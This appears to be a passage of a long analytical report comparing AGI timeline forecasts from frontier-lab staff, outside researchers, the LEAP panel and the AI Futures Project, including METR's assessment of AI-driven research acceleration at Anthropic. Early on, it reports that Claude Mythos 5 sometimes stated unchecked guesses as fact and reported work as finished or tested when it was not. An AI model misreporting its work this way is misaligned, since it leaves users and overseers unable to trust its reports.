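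For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic polled 16 people on whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that nobody thought this likely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic based its judgement about the risk mainly on this poll, and that one of the 16 never directly answered the question. In a shorter summary of the review, METR (2026) concluded that the poll gave little evidence about the level of risk, because it was small, its questions were coarse and their framing may have affected the answers.

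In April Anthropic published a second poll, of 18 people, on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software. Respondents thought the model was worse than a junior colleague at managing vague week-long tasks, checking its own work and judging which research was worth doing.

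Five of the 18 respondents gave at least even odds that a model could do a junior colleague's job by about July 2026. With a sample this small, the true share among similar staff could be anywhere from about an eighth to a half. Anthropic didn't discuss the answers with respondents this time. It suspected that doing so would have lowered the number, as it had in its previous poll. Such conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but they can also bias a poll if the company goes back only to the people who gave alarming answers.

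When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it relied on examples of the model's mistakes instead of a poll. Among 886 everyday uses of the model by Anthropic staff, it found 41 in which Claude stated an unchecked guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. This is better evidence about the model than 18 opinions, but it doesn't show what employees expect. Neither the Mythos 5 system card nor the Mythos 5.1 one gives a newer answer to the replacement question.

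### The fourfold speed-up

Anthropic has also asked staff how much faster AI makes them. The answers have risen quickly:

| When | Who answered | Speed-up they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
| February 2026 | 16 staff, on Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, from 1.3x to 8x |
| March 2026 | 130 staff, on Mythos Preview | About 4x |

The samples aren't really comparable. Anthropic recruited for the 2025 survey by advertising on internal channels and approaching people in a range of teams. Respondents said they used Claude in 60% of their work, according to Anthropic's summary. The February figures come from the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. Anthropic first published the 4x figure in April without giving the question or sample size. The Decoder later reported a March survey of 130 employees, almost certainly the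 same one, with a median of 4x, and noted that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses with low confidence that Mythos made Anthropic employees about 1.55x more productive, not 4x. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he writes that 4x, on a natural reading, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. If he came to believe the 4x figure, he would expect the Automated Coder in about 1.3 years rather than four.

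Employees can honestly report a 4x speed-up from AI while their employer gets much less. Take an engineer who spends half her week on coding that AI makes four times as fast, and the other half on meetings and decisions that it doesn't speed up. Her old week's work now takes five-eighths of a week, so her overall speed-up is 1.6x. She may also use AI for work she would not otherwise have done. Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that this was true of 27% of the work they did with Claude. If she estimates how long that work would have taken by hand, she will credit the AI with saving time she would never have spent.

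Even a genuine 4x speedup in researchers' work would not make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's rough model, the pace of research is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is how fast people work and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If *L* rises fourfold and *C* stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. His own guess is that people work 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress only about 18% faster.

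In the April system card, Anthropic agreed that the 4x uplift it had observed meant less than a doubling of progress. But it estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times that, or about 40x, while Greenblatt's formula requires only 5.3x. For 40x to produce only a doubling, the exponent on *L* would have to be about 0.25, and the lowest value Greenblatt calls even somewhat plausible is 0.3. Either Anthropic thinks faster staff help much less than Greenblatt thinks, or its staff weren't reporting speed as he defines it. Greenblatt raised the second possibility, suggesting that the survey might be "mostly capturing vibes".

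### Why self-reports run high

The best reason to doubt the 4x figure is a trial that METR ran in 2025. METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Current models are far better, so the 19% figure is no guide to their effect, but people may still be just as bad at noticing how long they take.

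METR, in its contribution to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, suspected that Anthropic staff had overestimated how much Mythos Preview sped up their work, though it hadn't examined how Anthropic ran the survey. An earlier METR survey, published in May 2026, asked technical workers how much AI changed the value of their work rather than its speed (METR, 2026). Respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

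METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group in that survey, and METR thinks this might be because they had its earlier findings in mind. This suggests that a respondent's answer depends partly on whether they have heard that people overestimate. It isn't evidence of what lab employees believe, because METR is an evaluator, not a lab.

In July, METR (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce to estimate how much AI speeds them up. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR adjusted for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and estimated a speed-up of 2.33x to 2.66x. It warned that even this could be too high, because AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for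 the same function, much of the extra code may be barely useful, and some researchers may be producing it because coding with AI is fun.

METR's range is well above Greenblatt's guess and well below what the staff reported. These figures are all for models from the first half of 2026, so none of them estimates the current speed-up. They matter for timelines because employees often base their timelines on how much AI helps them today. If they overestimate that, they will probably expect AGI too soon. Greenblatt thinks he would shorten his timeline if good measurements showed that the speed-up was much higher than he thinks, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it was much lower.

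### Who is missing, and how to ask them

In April 2023, Conjecture, a small AI safety start-up in London, asked 23 of its employees when they expected AGI and published their answers. But Conjecture was never a frontier lab, and it attracted people who were already worried about AI. The answers are also too old to show what anyone expects now.

The evidence for Anthropic includes polls on related questions. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, it is limited to scattered comments and whatever their researchers told Field and colleagues, who didn't reveal which labs their participants worked for. There is almost no evidence for xAI. Some lab staff sit on LEAP, a forecasting panel of AI experts, but too few to represent their companies.

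The evidence also largely leaves out non-technical staff. The lab employees in the interviews were all research scientists, and Anthropic's polls went to technical staff. Recruiters, salespeople, lawyers and policy staff appear only on the list of signatories, if at all. Their views are less useful for predicting AGI, but just as useful for understanding how expecting it affects people's lives.

A better survey would go to separate random samples of research, engineering and other staff at all five frontier labs. An outside organisation would run it, hide individual answers from employers and report no results for groups smaller than about ten people. The organisation would precisely define two or three milestones, such as the Automated Coder and AI that can do most remote work, and ask for the probability of each by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035. It would also ask respondents how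 long they had worked at the lab, how much of its stock they held and whether they used unreleased models. A few questions about the next six months would show which respondents forecast well.

Greenblatt would rather measure the speed-up by asking employees who have thought hard about the definitions than by asking an unbiased sample. An unbiased sample matters more for timelines, because the aim is to learn what staff in general expect, whether or not they have good reasons. With 400 random answers, the margin of error on any percentage would be about five points. Non-response would be a bigger problem. If people replied at the same rate as they did for Field and colleagues, the organisers would have to invite about 2,900 employees, and the 2,500 who didn't answer might well expect AGI later. The organisers could check by asking a random sample of them just one question, the year they expect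 AGI.

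## How outside surveys and forecasters compare

No lab appears to have asked its own staff when they expect AGI, but thousands of outside AI researchers and a panel of experienced forecasters have given dates for AGI or something close to it. Their typical date is around 2050, some twenty years later than Hassabis's. But a few specialists who follow the labs closely now think AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027, earlier than OpenAI's own target for a less independent system.

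### What AI researchers expected

The largest survey is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI venues, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the results. AI Impacts asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this was thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey's result.

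Few respondents may have expected the milestone in 2047 itself. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that some expected it within a few years and others in hundreds of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how AI Impacts combines such answers into one date. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, and the result can be fragile. If half the respondents were sure of the 2030s and the other half of the 2090s, the average curve would reach 50% by 2040 and stay there until 2090, so a few extra optimists or pessimists could move the median by decades.

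AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. The median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. This is a reason to suspect that the respondents' other dates, including those for AGI, are also too late, though it doesn't prove that they are.

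The best-known result of a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, is that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). The survey is often used as evidence for long timelines, but this result is little evidence of how long researchers think it will take to find what is missing. Hassabis might well have given the same answer, since he thinks AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs, and he expects it in 2028 or 2029.

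### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments) and members of the public over three years. Because many of the same people answer each time, the institute can tell whether they have changed their minds.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the dates a panel gave for AGI in April and May 2026. Under its strict definition, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming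 they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their median date under the same assumption was 2047.

Those dates assume AGI arrives this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Including that chance lowers the typical expert's probability of AGI by 2039 from 25% to 20%. It also moves the median from 2050 to about 2057, because an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, halfway between the expert figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that the experts expect AGI later than even the 2050 date suggests.

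The institute gave no AGI date for the public, but it did report when each group expected AI to achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median was 2037, later than the experts' 2030 and the superforecasters' 2028. The groups' median forecasts for the longest task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026 were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

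LEAP counts lab staff among its experts, so its AGI dates don't show whether lab staff differ from everyone else. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treated AI company employees as a separate group, alongside economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. But it asked about AI's effects on the American economy, and someone can expect AGI in 2028 and still expect its economic effects to take a decade to appear.

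Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, concluded from the first three waves that the vast majority of forecasts "fall far short" of lab leaders' warnings. They also found that about half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. An expert whose median forecast for AGI is 2050 may therefore still think AGI by 2032 is quite possible.

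The panel's views are slowly moving toward the labs'. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's ratings barely changed.

### Foreign policy experts and prediction markets

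The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts in 2026 about the world of 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost 70% expected frontier labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by then, and only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The experts split on whether a few actors would control the most advanced AI (46%) or dozens would have it (54%). These results don't show when the experts expected AGI. A respondent could agree with every majority view and still think AGI was fifty years away, because labs could become very powerful by selling AI that falls short of it.

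Prediction market forecasts fall between those of the surveys and the labs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* put the central estimates of both prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power in the 2030s in early 2026. Market prices can react to news within hours, so they have probably moved since. One weakness of these markets is that a bet on AGI in 2035 ties up money for years, and if AGI transforms the economy, the winnings may not be worth much to the winner.

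Metaculus, a forecasting site, pools its users' predictions without having them trade. Its users tend to predict early dates for AI, but not for everything. In late 2025, they didn't expect household robots that could do various chores until mid-2032.

### Why the dates cannot simply be lined up

The AI Impacts survey gives a reason for caution about all such numbers. Respondents asked about the full automation of all occupations gave a median of 2116, while those asked about every task gave 2047. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. Deployment takes time, but it is hard to see why businesses would wait 69 years to use machines already better and cheaper at everything.

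The same survey has a second inconsistency, which matters more for comparisons with the labs. 80,000 Hours reports that respondents gave a 25% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These estimates conflict, because a machine that can do every task can do AI research. The most likely explanation is that people picture different things when they hear "every task" than when they hear the name of a job, particularly their own. The survey can therefore be cited both for and against the claim that outside experts expect automated AI research soon.

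The format of an answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. In a 2023 study, also by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, had a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The effect is largest for very small probabilities, so format should change AGI dates far less, though it would be surprising if it didn't change them at all.

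LEAP's question design drew detailed criticism in November 2025. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match. The institute then reported the average prediction for the rapid scenario, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, since a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would answer 20%.

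Critics also objected that the "slow" scenario was not slow. In it, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher, which is more than Metaculus users expected by then. Panelists had no option with less progress. A co-author replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, that extra scenarios would have tired them out, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened, but accepted that the Forecasting Research Institute had described the results badly. The institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

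The critics were right about the reporting, but the reply to them is stronger on the scenarios, since the software half of the "slow" scenario looks unambitious a year later. The newer AGI question mostly avoids the problem, because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. The 2050 date is therefore for that agreement, which could come years after the technology.

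### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

The AI Futures Project has shown how its views changed in more detail than any other outside group. After it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its members moved their forecasts later. By the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

Others also became more cautious. Rob Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that in October 2025 people found AI agents too unreliable to use and considered GPT-5 a flop, although it was in line with the existing trend. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and within two months many programmers were handing it whole projects.

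In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by about a year and a half, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, partly because newer models had kept to the fast trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage with 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change relied more on judgement, since nobody has observed what task length corresponds to replacing a lab's engineers.

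By August the group had found a method that didn't depend on task length. It starts with *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. The method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, and then works out when the uplift will be high enough for an Automated Coder:

months to go = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which the milestone arrives and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's values of 2x, 20x and five months give about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The result is more sensitive to *d* than to *u*. Lowering today's uplift to 1.5x would delay the date by five months, while lengthening the doubling time to eight months would delay it by more than a year.

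The three forecasters still disagreed widely after combining this with other methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median as November 2027, Brendan Halstead's as January 2029 and Lifland's as January 2030. They disagreed much more about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

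The forecasts jumped again on November 10, just after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The group calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7x speed-up. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

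The group reached 2027 by several methods. Extending recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending a graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, while extending employees' own reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7x figure, which gave February 2027. Those runs come from a part of the model's range that the group had recently thought very unlikely, so either METR's estimate is too high or something in the model is wrong. The group suspects the model but hasn't found the problem.

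The 1.7x figure is also quite uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If it were 1.3 times, and the same share were due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2x, and there would be much less reason for the November revision.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown. He thinks many forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were progressing, and that some are now overreacting. He seems right about the overreaction, since much of the November change rests on one estimate with a wide range.

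### Outsiders with inside information

Some of the most bullish outsiders used to work at a lab. Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner were both researchers at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", according to *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of the essay. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. By November he was predicting very rapid progress very soon.

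Outside forecasts also rely on evidence from the labs. The AI Futures Project's uplift method uses surveys of Anthropic staff, whose answers METR and Greenblatt think are too high. The group reasonably argues that a constant bias wouldn't much affect the doubling time, but the bias may well have grown as AI became more fashionable inside the company. In April, some lab researchers the group respects still expected automated research sooner than it did, and the group counted this as weak evidence. The November forecasts depend mainly on what METR saw at Anthropic.

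Forecasts that rely on evidence from the labs can still be right, since the labs know best how fast they are moving. But an Anthropic employee who is reassured by independent forecasts of 2027 is partly counting Anthropic's evidence twice. The surveys are more independent but less well informed. LEAP's panelists answered six months before METR's report, and AI Impacts' 2023 respondents had never seen a useful AI agent. These differences in timing and information explain some of the twenty-year gap between surveys and labs, but probably not most of it, because LEAP's superforecasters had seen the spring's models and still said 2047.

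### Four things nobody knows

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in July 2026 that his timeline had shortened by about a year since January. He could imagine fully automated AI research in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028, but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He thought four uncertainties explained most of the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in fifteen to twenty-five years.

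Forecasts of AGI depend partly on how many skills automated AI research requires. Models are best at well-specified coding, which becomes a smaller part of lab staff's work as models take it over. Even on software tasks, METR's rule of thumb is that when a model succeeds half the time overall, it always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the middle third, so a lab without engineers would be stuck on the tasks its models always fail. The case for early dates is that AI doesn't have to match the best researchers at everything if enough copies work fast enough. METR's November estimate slightly favours this view, because it suggests that progress can speed up a lot while people still do the parts AI can't.

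Current models may lack something essential, such as the ability to produce original ideas or to learn new things from as few examples as people need. But in late 2025 sceptics said that agents would not be useful without continual learning or some other major advance, and agents became useful a few months later with no visible progress on any such advance. Results in mathematics have since weakened the sceptics' case further. In July Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in the field. By October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. He too had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and new ones. A sceptic can reply that the models are persistent rather than insightful. In May, for example, OpenAI's model disproved a famous conjecture by working through one possible approach after another. But if persistence is enough to solve hundreds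 of open problems, it may also be enough for much AI research.

**How far training on checkable tasks carries over to messy ones.** Labs train models heavily on problems such as coding, where a computer can mark the answer automatically. If the resulting skill carries over to open-ended work, more of the same training might be enough for AGI. If it doesn't, AI could be superhuman at coding but mediocre at managing. Andon Labs has put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs though the kitchen had no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin says AI has gone from catastrophic failure to "mere failure" on such tasks. Nobody has a good measure of whether AI's performance on messy tasks is catching up with its performance on checkable ones. This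 gap matters less for automating AI research, because a computer can often score the results of experiments. But LEAP's definition of AGI covers every desk job, so weak carry-over could easily delay AGI in that sense until the 2040s.

It is unclear how much a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. If a lab replaced its whole staff with AI, research might go only twice as fast because there were too few chips to run experiments, or it might go ten or twenty times as fast. Wiblin also expects growth in training to slow by about 2030. The supply of computing power for AI is tripling every year, partly because AI is taking chips and memory away from phones and games consoles, and by then there will be little left to take. The best reply is that this slowdown would come too late to matter if research is automated in 2027 or 2028. AI also does METR's tasks for about 3%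 of what a person would cost, so a lab could run its models thirty times as long on an important problem without paying more than it would for human staff, although this would use some of the same scarce chips.

Because of the limit on chips, progress may slow if AGI doesn't arrive by about 2030, and the wait could then be long. A sensible forecast might therefore peak in the next few years and have a long tail. Two people with nearly the same forecast could still report medians ten years apart, if one put 55% of the probability before 2030 and the other put 45% there.

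### Insiders and outsiders side by side

The table groups forecasts by roughly comparable milestones. The comparison is closest for AI research, although OpenAI's target is for a system that works under human supervision.

| Milestone | Who | When they said it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI that can do AI research** | | | |
| Automated AI researcher | Pachocki (OpenAI) | September 2026 | March 2028, a target |
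| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Fully automated AI research | Wiblin | July 2026 | Plausible in 2028, perhaps mid-2030s |
| AI able to do an AI researcher's job | AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | 5% by 2033 |
| **AI that can do most or all cognitive work** | | | |
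| Most white-collar work | Kaplan (Anthropic) | December 2025 | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| All human cognitive capabilities | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| All white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| AGI, definitions vary | Prediction markets | Early 2026 | 2030s |
| Nearly all non-physical work | LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
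| Nearly all non-physical work | LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Every task | AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | 2047 |

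## Why people inside the labs expect AGI sooner

Hassabis expects AGI about twenty years before the typical LEAP expert does. Several things could explain why people who build AI expect AGI sooner than most people who study or forecast it. They may know things that outsiders don't. People who already expected AGI soon may have been more likely to take jobs at the labs. Colleagues may persuade each other that AGI is closer, or predicting AGI soon may be good for business.

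If lab staff expect AGI sooner because they have better information, outsiders should move their own forecasts towards those of staff. If labs mostly attract people who already believed AGI was near, the agreement among staff adds little evidence beyond whatever convinced them before they joined. Their forecasts could still be right, even if they also have a commercial interest in promoting them.

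### What staff can see

If lab staff expect AGI sooner because they know more, outsiders' forecasts should move closer to theirs when a lab publishes what it knows or gives an outsider access. Anthropic has done both to some extent.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) includes figures the company had not published before. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

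Anthropic warns that the 52x speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved, and that it doesn't mean real training runs could be 52 times as fast. The test also gives the AI a fixed goal. AI's ability to take over research depends more on whether it can choose what to do next, and there is less evidence that it can.

To test this, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, while the best model of November 2025 won 51%. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time.

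A model with those two scores would beat researchers more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were wrong turns, which seems unlikely at a leading lab. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence for short timelines than the 64% itself.

A team of Claude agents did much better than two human researchers in an experiment on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or about $22 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

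Anyone can read these figures, so they can't explain much of the remaining gap between insiders and outsiders. But staff also use models that outsiders can't. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described one that was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and would stay inside the company, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It was only about a month ahead on Anthropic's own capabilities index, though Mowshowitz suspected the index understated the difference.

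Outsiders have to rely on much cruder evidence, such as revenue. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that frontier companies' revenue had grown 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8x. But Anthropic had been growing about 10x a year and OpenAI 3x to 4x, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company sped up.

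In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported some of what its staff could already see. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, but Claude graded them, so the figure is debatable. The steep rise is harder to dismiss, and people at Anthropic would have noticed it months before anyone else.

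### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an experiment on the value of inside information. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

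The part of the analysis that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.9 figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's final estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks, was that the pace had roughly doubled.

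METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

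Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR wrote that much of the full evidence still had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

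The assessment still supports the information explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5x in a system card about six weeks before METR reported, so the insiders were closer to METR's eventual estimate than well-informed outsiders were. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see steady progress apart from one jump, at Mythos. The scores of internal models make that view hard to believe.

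METR was an imperfect test case. Its staff spent eleven weeks among Anthropic employees and depended on Anthropic for data. One of them declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It published no date for AGI, so it confirmed one of the reasons lab staff have for short timelines but did not confirm the timelines themselves.

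If METR is right, Anthropic's staff may have exaggerated their own speed-up less than it seemed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double. Her model is much like Greenblatt's, but it gives equal weight to researchers' work and computing power for experiments, and it implies that they would have to work four to nine times as fast. Working faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10x, compared with the roughly 12x that staff informally report.

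That agreement may be partly luck. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, which METR would not find surprising, the same model would give a speed-up of roughly 2x to 2.6x, before accounting for easy ideas running out.

Timing is a bigger problem for the explanation that insiders have private information. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, but Amodei was already predicting 2026 or 2027 in January 2025. Insiders may have had other private evidence then, but this acceleration can't be why their dates were early in the first place.

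### Who takes the job

Legg's forecast is the clearest case of someone forming their view of AGI before working at a lab. Since 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, he has given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. When he first made that forecast, he had no unreleased models to look at, no DeepMind colleagues to persuade him and no DeepMind shares. The early labs must have recruited heavily from people like him, because anyone who thought AGI was a century away had little reason to risk an academic career on it.

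Selection can have a large effect on what a lab's researchers expect, even if nobody learns anything new or changes their mind. Suppose that 10% of qualified researchers expect AGI within five years, and that they are nine times as likely as the others to join a lab. Half of the lab's researchers will then expect AGI within five years. If those who don't expect it are also more likely to leave, that share will keep rising.

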